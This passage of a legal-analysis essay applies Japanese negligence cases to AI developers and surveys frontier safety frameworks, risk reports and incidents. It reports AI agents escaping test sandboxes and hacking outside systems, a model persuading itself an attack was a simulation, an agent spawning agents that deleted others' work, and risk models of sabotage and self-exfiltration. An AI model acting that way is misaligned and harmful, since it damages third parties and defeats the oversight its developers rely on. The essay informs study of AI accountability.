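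The Tokyo High Court separately fined the company and three former executives only 200,000 yen each (then about $1,900) for the false reports to the ministry, according to Automotive Fleet's *Japanese Court Rules Against Mitsubishi in Truck Safety Case* (2008).

### Water heaters that other people had rewired

Mitsubishi blamed its customers, but the water-heater maker Paloma had a stronger version of that defence. Its gas heaters had a fan to blow the exhaust outdoors, and someone had rewired some of them to run even when the fan did not. When the fan was off, the gas burned incompletely and filled homes with carbon monoxide.

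The Tokyo District Court convicted Paloma's president and its head of quality control in May 2010. A Chuo University seminar handout summarises the arguments. The defence said that other people had created the danger by tampering with the heaters' wiring, and that Tokyo Gas and the economy ministry could also have prevented the accidents. The court replied that the rewiring had already caused many deaths and injuries, that rewired heaters were still in use around the country, and that someone might rewire more. It held that Paloma could not leave the problem to users, repairers, gas companies or the ministry, and that it had to warn people properly about the rewiring and inspect and recall the heaters it could trace.

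The principle of trust was therefore of little help to Paloma's managers, because they had reason to know that people were misusing the product in a particular way and dying as a result.

In the Mitsubishi case, the truck's operator had overloaded it and had not checked that the wheel nuts were properly tightened. The Supreme Court accepted this, but agreed with the trial court that a manufacturer should expect treatment this bad when designing a truck. A manufacturer must plan for how people actually use its products, including some uses it has told them to avoid.

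### Warnings before any accident

A disaster can be foreseeable even without an earlier accident. In 1982 a fire at the Hotel New Japan in Tokyo killed more than thirty people, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the hotel's president in November 1993. According to the Kobe District Court (2012), which summarised that decision when it tried JR West's former safety director, the hotel lacked legally required fire-safety equipment, the fire authorities had repeatedly told it to correct this, and the president was well aware of the problems.

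On those facts, the president could easily foresee that a fire might spread before staff could control it, and that guests who did not know the building might die. It did not matter how the fire might start. The precaution was also clear, because the law already required either sprinklers or fire-resistant compartments. In 1988, Matsumiya saw the trial court's judgment as part of a trend in how courts treated managers after large fires.

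A case from Sapporo may be closer to the position of an AI developer that receives a warning from an outside tester. In early 1998, a gas company inspected a block of flats and found that the metal flues from many of the water heaters had rusted through. It told the president of the company that owned the building that residents were at risk of carbon monoxide poisoning and that all the flues needed replacing. According to the judgment, the president then had a duty to warn the residents at once and have the flues replaced. The court imposed a suspended sentence of one year's imprisonment. The president had little left to foresee, because the gas company had already identified the building, the fault, the likely harm and the remedy.

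The most recent convictions followed a bus crash at Karuizawa on 15 January 2016. A coach taking students on a ski trip gathered speed down a mountain road, missed a bend and fell down a slope. Thirteen passengers and both drivers died, and 26 passengers were injured. The Nagano District Court (2023) sentenced the bus company's president to three years' imprisonment and its operations manager to four.

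Funayama (船山, 2024), in *輸送安全を担う企業トップの過失犯*, describes what the manager and the president each knew. The manager had interviewed the driver, whom the company hired about two weeks before the crash, and had learned that he had not driven a large bus in his most recent job, which had lasted about five years. The president had no direct dealings with the driver. But in February 2015 a government audit had found that the company was not properly instructing its drivers, testing their aptitude or carrying out the required checks before they set off. Both men were instructed to correct this, and the president knew that the manager had changed nothing. The court found that, by three months before the crash, the president knew that the manager was unfit for the job and that a fatal accident could happen at any time if a driver was unskilled, exhausted or ill.

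The defence argued that the two men could be guilty only if they had recognised a realistic danger. The court accepted that vague unease would not be enough, but held that the men did not need to foresee the driver's particular mistake or the particular crash. It was enough that they had no basis for trusting his ability to handle a large bus and knew that this could lead to a fatal accident. They should have tested him, given him any training he needed and kept him off the route until he was ready. In support, the court quoted Justice Onuki's opinion in the JR West case that the foreseeability required depends on the precaution in question. That opinion explained an acquittal, but it helped to justify a conviction here because the precaution was ordinary, was already required by law and concerned only one driver.

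The Tokyo High Court (2026) dismissed both men's appeals on 22 May. The main issue was whether they could have predicted the accident, according to Jiji Press' *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa* (2026).

Funayama supports the trial court's approach and favours a moderate version of the vague-apprehension theory, which he calls the theory of reasonable apprehension. He writes that a motorist should slow down if it suddenly starts to rain, even without knowing at which junction a motorcycle will appear. But the Nagano court did not need that theory, because it had evidence about a particular driver and a failing safety system.

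### The safety director and the derailment in Hokkaido

Public prosecutors chose to charge only one JR West executive over the Amagasaki derailment. He had run the company's safety office and was head of its railway division when the rebuilt curve opened on 21 December 1996.

Less than three weeks before it opened, another company's freight train had derailed on a curve in Hokkaido. The driver had become drowsy, and the train had gathered speed down a long slope and entered the curve at about 118 km/h, where the limit was 60. According to Maeda's 2017 commentary, prosecutors charged the director partly because he had remarked that an automatic stop would have prevented such an accident. The evidence in the Kobe judgment is weaker. The director attended a meeting on 25 December at which one of the papers listed the Hokkaido derailment as an accident that the newer type of automatic stop would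 have prevented, but the judgment does not attribute the remark to him.

It would probably have made little difference if he had said it. The paper argued for fitting the newer device on other lines and did not say where stops were needed. The Hokkaido accident also involved a freight train that had picked up speed on a slope, whereas the track before the Amagasaki curve was flat and the danger was that a commuter train's driver would fail to brake. No railway, including the company that owned the track in Hokkaido, had responded to that accident by fitting automatic stops that checked speed on curves. The court concluded that knowing about the Hokkaido accident would not have led the director to see the Amagasaki curve as especially dangerous.

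An automatic stop for this curve would have cost only 800,000 to 1.2 million yen, and the court found that it would have worked. But the director was on trial for failing to single out this curve. JR West had 7,749 curves with speed limits by the time of the accident, and nobody had advised him that this one was dangerous. The company's existing programme didn't show which curves were dangerous either, since calculations after the accident found that most of the curves it had already equipped posed no risk of overturning a train. A low price therefore doesn't create a duty by itself, because the accused must also have had a reason to take the precaution in that place.

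The prosecutors also argued that a driver was bound to take the curve too fast sooner or later, an argument that later failed against the presidents. The court said that foreseeing this amounted to little more than vague apprehension. It criticised JR West's analysis of the risk on curves and allowed that one might fault the director for a lack of foresight in the everyday sense, but it treated the company's failings as separate from his own duty. The prosecutors did not appeal, according to *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution* (Kitagawa, 2014).

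The court said that if the director had actually recognised the danger at this curve, it would have had to judge his duty on that basis. A paper about the Amagasaki curve would therefore have been much stronger evidence than one about Hokkaido. Similarly, if an AI executive remarks after an incident at another company that a better filter would have prevented it, the remark shows that the executive knows what filters are for. Evidence that the executive had also seen results showing the same weakness in their own company's filter would be far more damaging.

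### When an earlier failure counts as the same thing

In every conviction described here, the accused knew something about the type of hub, the way of rewiring a heater, the building or the driver that later caused the harm. The safety director knew only of a different kind of accident on another company's line. A record of earlier failures is very valuable to a prosecutor because it shows that the danger is real and how it arises, and it usually shows what needs fixing.

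Lawyers in an AI case would argue about how similar the earlier failures had to be. Developers replace their models often, and the defence would say that a weakness in last year's model is no evidence of one in this year's. The Mitsubishi decision gives the prosecution some support. Mitsubishi had made seven versions of its hub, and only eight of the first sixteen failures involved the version that later killed the woman in Yokohama. The Supreme Court cited both figures, and treated the failures of the other versions as part of the evidence that the company's hubs might be too weak. But all the versions broke in the same way, so a prosecutor would need to show that the old and new AI models shared the weakness, perhaps because they used the same filter or because the same trick defeated both.

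The defence could also distinguish a failed safety test from the records Mitsubishi and Paloma had of products failing in customers' hands. Nobody is hurt when a developer's staff get past a filter in a test, and the staff may have used skills or access that an ordinary user lacks. But the Sapporo case suggests that an inspection can be enough to make harm foreseeable if it finds a fault in equipment that people are using and makes clear how the fault could hurt them. The closest equivalent would be a test of the released model using methods available to any customer.

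### Winny and the user who means to do wrong

The users in these cases were careless or unlucky, or had tampered with a heater, but none of them set out to kill, unlike the man in Osaka who poisons eleven people. The closest Supreme Court decision on a software maker whose users deliberately broke the law is the Winny case of December 2011, which concerned copyright.

Winny was a free program that let people share files directly with each other and made it hard to tell who had shared what. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released it in 2002 and continued to improve it. After two users shared films and games without permission, prosecutors charged Kaneko with assisting their copyright offences. The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009 because he had not encouraged people to use Winny illegally.

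The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal but thought the High Court's test too narrow. Winny had lawful and unlawful uses, and each user chose between them. The Court held that a program's author does not become an accomplice to copyright infringement merely by knowing and accepting that people might use the program to infringe, because such a rule would discourage software development too much. The author must know of and accept something more concrete, such as a particular infringement that is about to happen, or a high probability that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the program will use it to infringe.

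The Court thought Winny had in fact reached that second level. Evidence suggested that users were sharing about 40 per cent of the files on the network in breach of copyright. But Kaneko had warned users not to infringe copyright, and the prosecution had not proved that he knew and accepted how widespread infringement had become. Justice Otani dissented, believing that Kaneko had known.

The decision concerned intent to assist a crime, not negligence. Under its reasoning, convicting an AI developer's staff of assisting the murders in Osaka would be very hard, because they knew nothing of the man's plan and did not accept that anyone would die. Professional negligence requires no such acceptance. Someone who hopes that nobody will misuse a product can still be guilty of failing to take a precaution. Kaneko's warnings to users helped to show that he did not intend to assist their crimes. In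 a negligence case, the court would ask whether a warning was enough, and in Paloma's case it was not.

The defence can still cite Winny by analogy. The Court was unwilling to hold a toolmaker responsible for users' choices when he knew only in general terms that some might misuse the tool, and it worried about discouraging useful work. A court trying a negligence case might share both concerns and ask for evidence that people were using the model to plan attacks or could easily do so. A developer that monitors its users may have that evidence. But people trying to make poisons, unlike those who shared files illegally, will be a tiny fraction of all users, so prosecutors could almost never meet a test based on the proportion of users who break the law.

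The defence could also argue that the deaths resulted from the murderer's own free choice and not from the developer's carelessness. One way to approach this is the Supreme Court's test in the Mitsubishi decision, which was whether the death realised the danger that the duty was meant to prevent. A filter against requests about poisons exists largely to stop people who want to poison someone, so if the developer's staff had a duty to repair it, deliberate poisoning is the kind of harm that the duty was meant to prevent. No court has applied this reasoning to an AI developer. The defence could reply that the Court described the truck operator's conduct as falling short of abnormal or egregious misuse, and that murder is plainly worse than overloading a truck. But the Court was asking what a manufacturer should expect, and a developer that has published a threat model about malicious users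 would struggle to claim that it did not expect one.

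## How specific the developers' statements are

A prosecutor would look for a document in which the developer had described roughly what later happened. The most helpful details would be the harm, how it would come about, the AI model involved, how likely the harm was and which safeguard was weak. JR West's presidents knew in general terms how a speeding train could kill people, but not which of several thousand curves was especially dangerous. The Mitsubishi managers knew which part kept breaking. Some of AI developers' published statements are vaguer than what the presidents knew, and others are nearly as precise as what the managers knew.

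### Extinction warnings and risk factors for investors

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was or what kind of system might do it.

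Some executives have given probabilities for the harm they fear. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That phrase could cover a war, an engineered pandemic, a dictatorship or humanity losing control of AI. TEPCO's executives had a more specific forecast, which gave an earthquake's magnitude, a strip of seabed and a 30-year period, and the courts still acquitted them.

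Warnings like these also tend to concern future systems. A person can fear that AI will eventually escape human control without recognising that a model now on sale could help a man in Osaka poison eleven people.

Securities filings contain more detail, but mostly about a different kind of harm. Lawyers write the list of risks, known as risk factors, for investors, so the items usually describe a loss to the company, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Deaths, if mentioned at all, appear as the reason for a lawsuit. American rules discourage risk factors so general that any company could list them, but they don't require a probability, and companies usually write that something "could" or "may" happen. A filing could show that a company had thought about people misusing its models, but it would add little on foreseeability unless it named a model and a fault.

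### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework. The common core of these policies is a set of capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a detailed threshold for which dangers the company tracks. The three it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A danger must meet five conditions to be tracked. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm, and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also have been impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must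 be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for weapons if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI states that it expects terrorist attacks with known agents to become significantly more likely and more frequent as a result. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI wrote that such a new agent could kill millions.

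For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High threshold means that a model can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or can automatically find and exploit useful weaknesses. Critical means that it can automatically find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. For self-improvement, High means that the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical means that it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI commits not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards that model would need.

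One passage on cyberattacks is much more specific than the rest. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that some models might be able to act on their own for long periods and get past technical restraints such as sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which developers test them. It warned that such models could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Fifteen months later OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that use computers to carry out tasks, had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had described in 2025 how a model might escape and which kind of safeguard it might get past, but not which model would do so or who the victim would be.

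Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" through which a model could cause severe harm, and then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need. A prosecutor would probably quote that phrase, but a corporate policy does not use "foreseeable" to mean concrete foreseeability under Article 211. Google might also foresee a path for AI in general that a particular manager could not foresee for a particular model. Still, having published the framework, Google would have trouble claiming that nobody there had considered such a path.

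Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks is similar. A third level, which Google describes as exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm on the same scale. Two more concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher one if it can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost.

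The version Google published in April 2026 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. One covers help with weapons attacks that "could result in significant but not severe harm". The other covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that they might significantly undermine human control.

Google tests a new model before its first external release and sets alert thresholds that should be triggered before the model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptable. They can consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, how well the safeguards held up in testing, and whether a competitor already offers the same capability with weaker protection. Google's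 framework doesn't give the likelihood of the harms it covers or list which models have reached which level, so a prosecutor would learn more from one model's safety case than from the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

- **Known types of chemical and biological weapon.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
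- **New types of weapon.** The model can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** Misaligned systems are ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The threshold covers AI with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
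- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

Defence counsel in the Osaka case could argue that neither the harm nor the user fits these definitions. Eleven deaths are far fewer than OpenAI's thousands, and a man with no scientific training is neither the novice OpenAI describes nor Anthropic's science graduate. The argument about numbers is weak, because poisoning eleven people is the same kind of harm as poisoning a thousand, and Google's new lower tier might cover it anyway. The argument about training is stronger, because a model that can help a chemistry graduate may be no use to someone who can't follow its instructions. The prosecution would need expert evidence that this model was useful to such a person.

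A threshold alone also gives no information about any particular product. JR West had a criterion for fitting automatic train stops, and the Amagasaki curve met it, but so did a great many other curves, which is partly why meeting it proved so little. Far fewer products reach an AI threshold, so an announcement that a model has reached one, or might have, is more informative.

### Announcements about a named model

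Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and offered Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. It treats the model as capable of helping to make known types of chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold for new types, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

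Together, these statements mean that Anthropic was selling a model that it believed would be dangerous without its filters. The statements are specific about the harm, the model and the safeguard that matters. Anthropic was optimistic about the safeguard, at least for cyberattacks, and wrote that breaking it was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Anthropic has also reworded the threshold for new types of weapon. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In August Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such groups significant help but maintained that the models did not meet the new threshold. The rewording affects what the company has promised to do, but a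 court would be more interested in what its staff believed the model could do, which the rewording does not change.

OpenAI made a similar announcement about an unreleased model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company's latest tests had led it to conclude the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. That wording is cautious, and the High Court in the TEPCO case distinguished an unwillingness to rule out an earthquake from a finding that one was likely. But the seismologists had no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, whereas OpenAI had tested the model itself.

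### Ratings in Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report adds a judgement of how likely the harm is. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapon as low but with substantial uncertainty.

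These ratings are for catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. They are a poor guide to the risk of smaller disasters, because a model could be fairly likely to contribute to eleven deaths in Osaka and still pose a very low risk of destabilising the world. The prosecution therefore could not use a "low" rating as an admission that the poisoning was foreseeable, and the defence could not use a "very low" rating as evidence that it wasn't.

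The reasoning behind a rating is often more specific than the rating itself. In February Anthropic said harm from sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior engineers do. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. The company monitors that work in several ways, so the condition hasn't necessarily been met. But a conditional warning becomes more specific as its condition gets closer to being met, and the people who wrote it are well placed to notice that.

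In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low", citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

Those arguments run to great length. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how they fit together. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. Among them, a model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company or undermine decisions in a major government. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic then multiplies three quantities:

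*risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would be expected to cause × share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent*

The first quantity is high for known types of misalignment because Anthropic has seen examples of them. Anthropic rates the overall risk low only because it considers the other two quantities low. Much of the argument also depends on the assumption that models cannot yet scheme without leaving evidence that monitoring would catch. A prosecutor would care more about the first quantity than the final rating, because by rating it high, Anthropic accepts that its models sometimes misbehave in ways it has observed.

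The ratings are hard to interpret. In a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so the conclusion is partly a matter of impression. He is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium".

Changing one word can seem to change a developer's risk assessment. In the summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic first wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". On 25 June it changed "low" to "very low". Anthropic explains in the change log that it was correcting the summary to match the detailed alignment risk section. This is plausible, because the word "remains" was there from the start and Anthropic's existing rating was "very low". Anthropic had also used that rating in an April assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview,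 although it put the risk higher than for previous models.

Seven weeks after the correction, the August report changed the rating to "low" after all. A prosecutor who compared the three versions would have little proof that Anthropic had played down a known danger, because the June correction added no new path, fault or test result, and the August change reflected incidents that the company discovered only in late July.

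The August report gives numerical estimates for new types of weapon. As Mowshowitz describes them, Anthropic put the chance that any given well-resourced group would try to create such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 per cent. It put the chance that a successful group would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. Anthropic's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, as one would expect with about ten such groups in the world.

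The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. The numbers also seem to describe the danger from weapons programmes in general, rather than how much any version of Claude adds to it. They resemble the 20 per cent figure for the whole Japan Trench, which needed several more steps before it could be applied to Fukushima Daiichi.

### Eleven months without biological-weapon filters

Anthropic's August report also describes things that had already gone wrong. The most serious problem involved the filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

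The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both the filters and the record-keeping, so nobody could find the traffic later without going back to the original transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even people seeking known types of weapon. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

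Anthropic then used another of its models to check every message that people had sent during those months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

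It also revised its February rating for the affected type of risk from "very low" to "low", explaining that it had not considered these platforms. The original rating was wrong because it was based on the assumption that the filters were running everywhere.

Suppose that one of those 50,000 people had used the gap to make a poison. The August report would be strong evidence of what went wrong, but not of what anyone at Anthropic could have foreseen at the time, because Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the gap. The TEPCO courts refused to reason backwards from the disaster, so the prosecution would need earlier evidence, such as a message in which an engineer asked whether the internal setting affected the filters.

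Harm is more foreseeable once a company knows of the fault. Anthropic's managers closed the gap, but if they had learned of it in April 2026 and left it open, they would have known which model was affected, which safeguard was missing, who had access and what kind of harm could result. That is more than the Mitsubishi managers knew about their hubs.

Anthropic's statement about faults it has not found is the one most likely to matter in a future case. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that finding this gap made it think "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. This is more than vague apprehension, because it rests on a real failure and concerns a specific kind of fault, a filter turned off by mistake. But Anthropic didn't identify where any others might be. The railway presidents faced similar uncertainty about which curves were dangerous, though Anthropic can search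 its own systems far more easily than JR West could analyse thousands of curves. If grounds for unease create a duty to investigate, as one view holds, this statement would probably be enough to create one.

In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. The access had been open for several weeks when an outsider reported it to the company in April 2026. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken customer data or a copy of a model.

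The same report describes faults that are very specific but far from any injury. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to check for bad intentions. They try not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, because the model might learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished the reasoning in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and smaller shares for three other models. It had believed the problem was almost entirely solved, but then found more of it.

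Mowshowitz also lists a case in which an employee's unmonitored agent started other agents with access to very sensitive resources, and one of them accidentally deleted other people's work. In another of his examples, Anthropic discovered that it had repeatedly trained models on transcripts of AI systems pretending to be well behaved, because the filters meant to remove them were misconfigured for several generations of models. A court would find a named model and a definite fault in each case, but no account of how the fault could lead to someone's death. The nurse in the electric scalpel case, by contrast, could foresee an injury to the patient.

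The published report is also less specific than the original. Anthropic had an instance of Claude compare the draft with internal records, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a more abstract account. Employees who had read the unredacted version would know more than the public does, and a prosecutor who obtained that version could show that they did.

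### Agents that entered other companies' systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped its research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The document identifies specific gaps in OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. Its research environments also needed stronger isolation from the internet and from one another. After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume once that work was secure enough. A significant number of tasks were still on hold four weeks later.

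OpenAI also described a new monitoring system. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

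Together, the document and the Astra announcement identify a model that might have Critical abilities, a path that agents had already taken and the weaknesses that had let them through. But Article 211 covers only death and injury, and breaking into a technology company's computers doesn't physically hurt anyone. The framework partly fills this gap, because OpenAI warned there that a model with Critical abilities could lead to catastrophe if someone used it to hack military or industrial systems. If an escaped agent disabled a hospital's computers and patients died, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer's staff could foresee an agent reaching that kind of system. The Hugging Face incident would make this much easier to show than it was in June.

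Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By Mowshowitz's account, it found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months, according to a letter to it from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its next action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. According to Anthropic, the model then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

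That describes very precisely how a disaster could begin, with a capable model attacking a real target because it believes the target is part of a test. The August risk report has no threat model for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves. Anthropic has therefore published detailed accounts of real intrusions by its models without rating the chance that a future intrusion would kill someone.

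### Which statements describe a known defect

The table sorts the statements by what a court could learn from each about a particular danger.

| Statement | Harm | Path | Model | Likelihood | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 extinction statement | Human extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Executive's personal estimate | Undefined | No | No | A percentage | No |
| Typical risk factor in a securities filing | Mostly losses to the company | In general terms | Rarely | No | Rarely |
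| Threshold in a safety framework | Usually mass casualties | In outline | No | No | Rarely |
| Announcement that a model has reached a threshold, or may have | Usually mass casualties | In outline | Yes | No | Reliance on safeguards |
| Rating in a risk report | Global catastrophe | Yes | Yes | A word such as "low" | In part |
| Filter gap | Biological or chemical attack | Yes | Yes | "Very unlikely" to have added risk | Yes |
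| Test-environment incidents | Intrusion into other systems | Yes | In part | No | Yes |

The statements in the first three rows resemble the knowledge that a speeding train will derail. They would not establish concrete foreseeability alone, and a prosecutor who led with the extinction statement would risk the answer the Supreme Court gave in the JR West case.

A threshold is also general until the company applies it to a product, after which it is more like TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation for a single site. The ratings are about as specific as an applied threshold. Their pathways are detailed and concern identifiable models, but they lead to global catastrophe rather than the smaller accidents that are more likely to come before a Japanese court.

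The filter gap and the test-environment incidents are the closest to Mitsubishi's hubs, because each involved a particular safeguard that had failed. Unlike with the hubs, nobody is known to have been hurt, and the developers responded soon after they found out. The strongest evidence in the Osaka case would be a system card in which the developer acknowledged that its public model could help make a poison if the filters failed, together with an internal record showing that the filters were failing when the man used the model. Anthropic published something close to both in the summer of 2026, but by then it had turned the filters back on.

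## How much weight a risk assessment carries and who knew of it

A warning can describe the right danger and still be too weak to support a conviction. TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami was specific to one power station, but the courts discounted it because the forecast behind it lacked generally accepted support, its publisher had little confidence in it and the authorities had not fully adopted it. A court could examine a developer's risk report in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the seismologists were warning of a danger, while a risk report mostly argues that the danger is small.

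### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all the work of its researchers. Its tests could no longer settle whether this was true. The model had done almost as well as possible on most of one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out a match for an entry-level researcher. The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software.

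METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The most reassuring answer on the survey was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so it covered both someone who put the chance at 45 per cent and someone who put it at zero. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

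A second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR still objected to the wording of the survey, in which the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It also thought Anthropic had chosen the wrong threshold, because AI could speed up research dangerously even while people chose what to study.

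METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model also suggested this, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science.

A review like this might help a prosecutor show that the company had no good reason to feel safe, but the prosecution would still need positive evidence that the harm could happen. The High Court in the TEPCO case refused to make the executives prove the forecast wrong, and by the same logic an AI executive would not have to prove a "very low" rating right. The Supreme Court could dismiss Mitsubishi's poorly supported theory about worn hubs because sixteen hubs had already broken. Similarly, an unsupported rating would stop protecting the accused once they knew of real failures, but without any failures, the lack of support would prove little.

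METR's terms of access also affect how much weight its opinion carries. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text. A court might therefore give more weight to METR's criticisms, which Anthropic allowed it to publish, than to its agreement with the conclusion. For future reviews, METR wants to limit the company's control to removing sensitive details.

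Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the published version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

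### Low probability and low reliability

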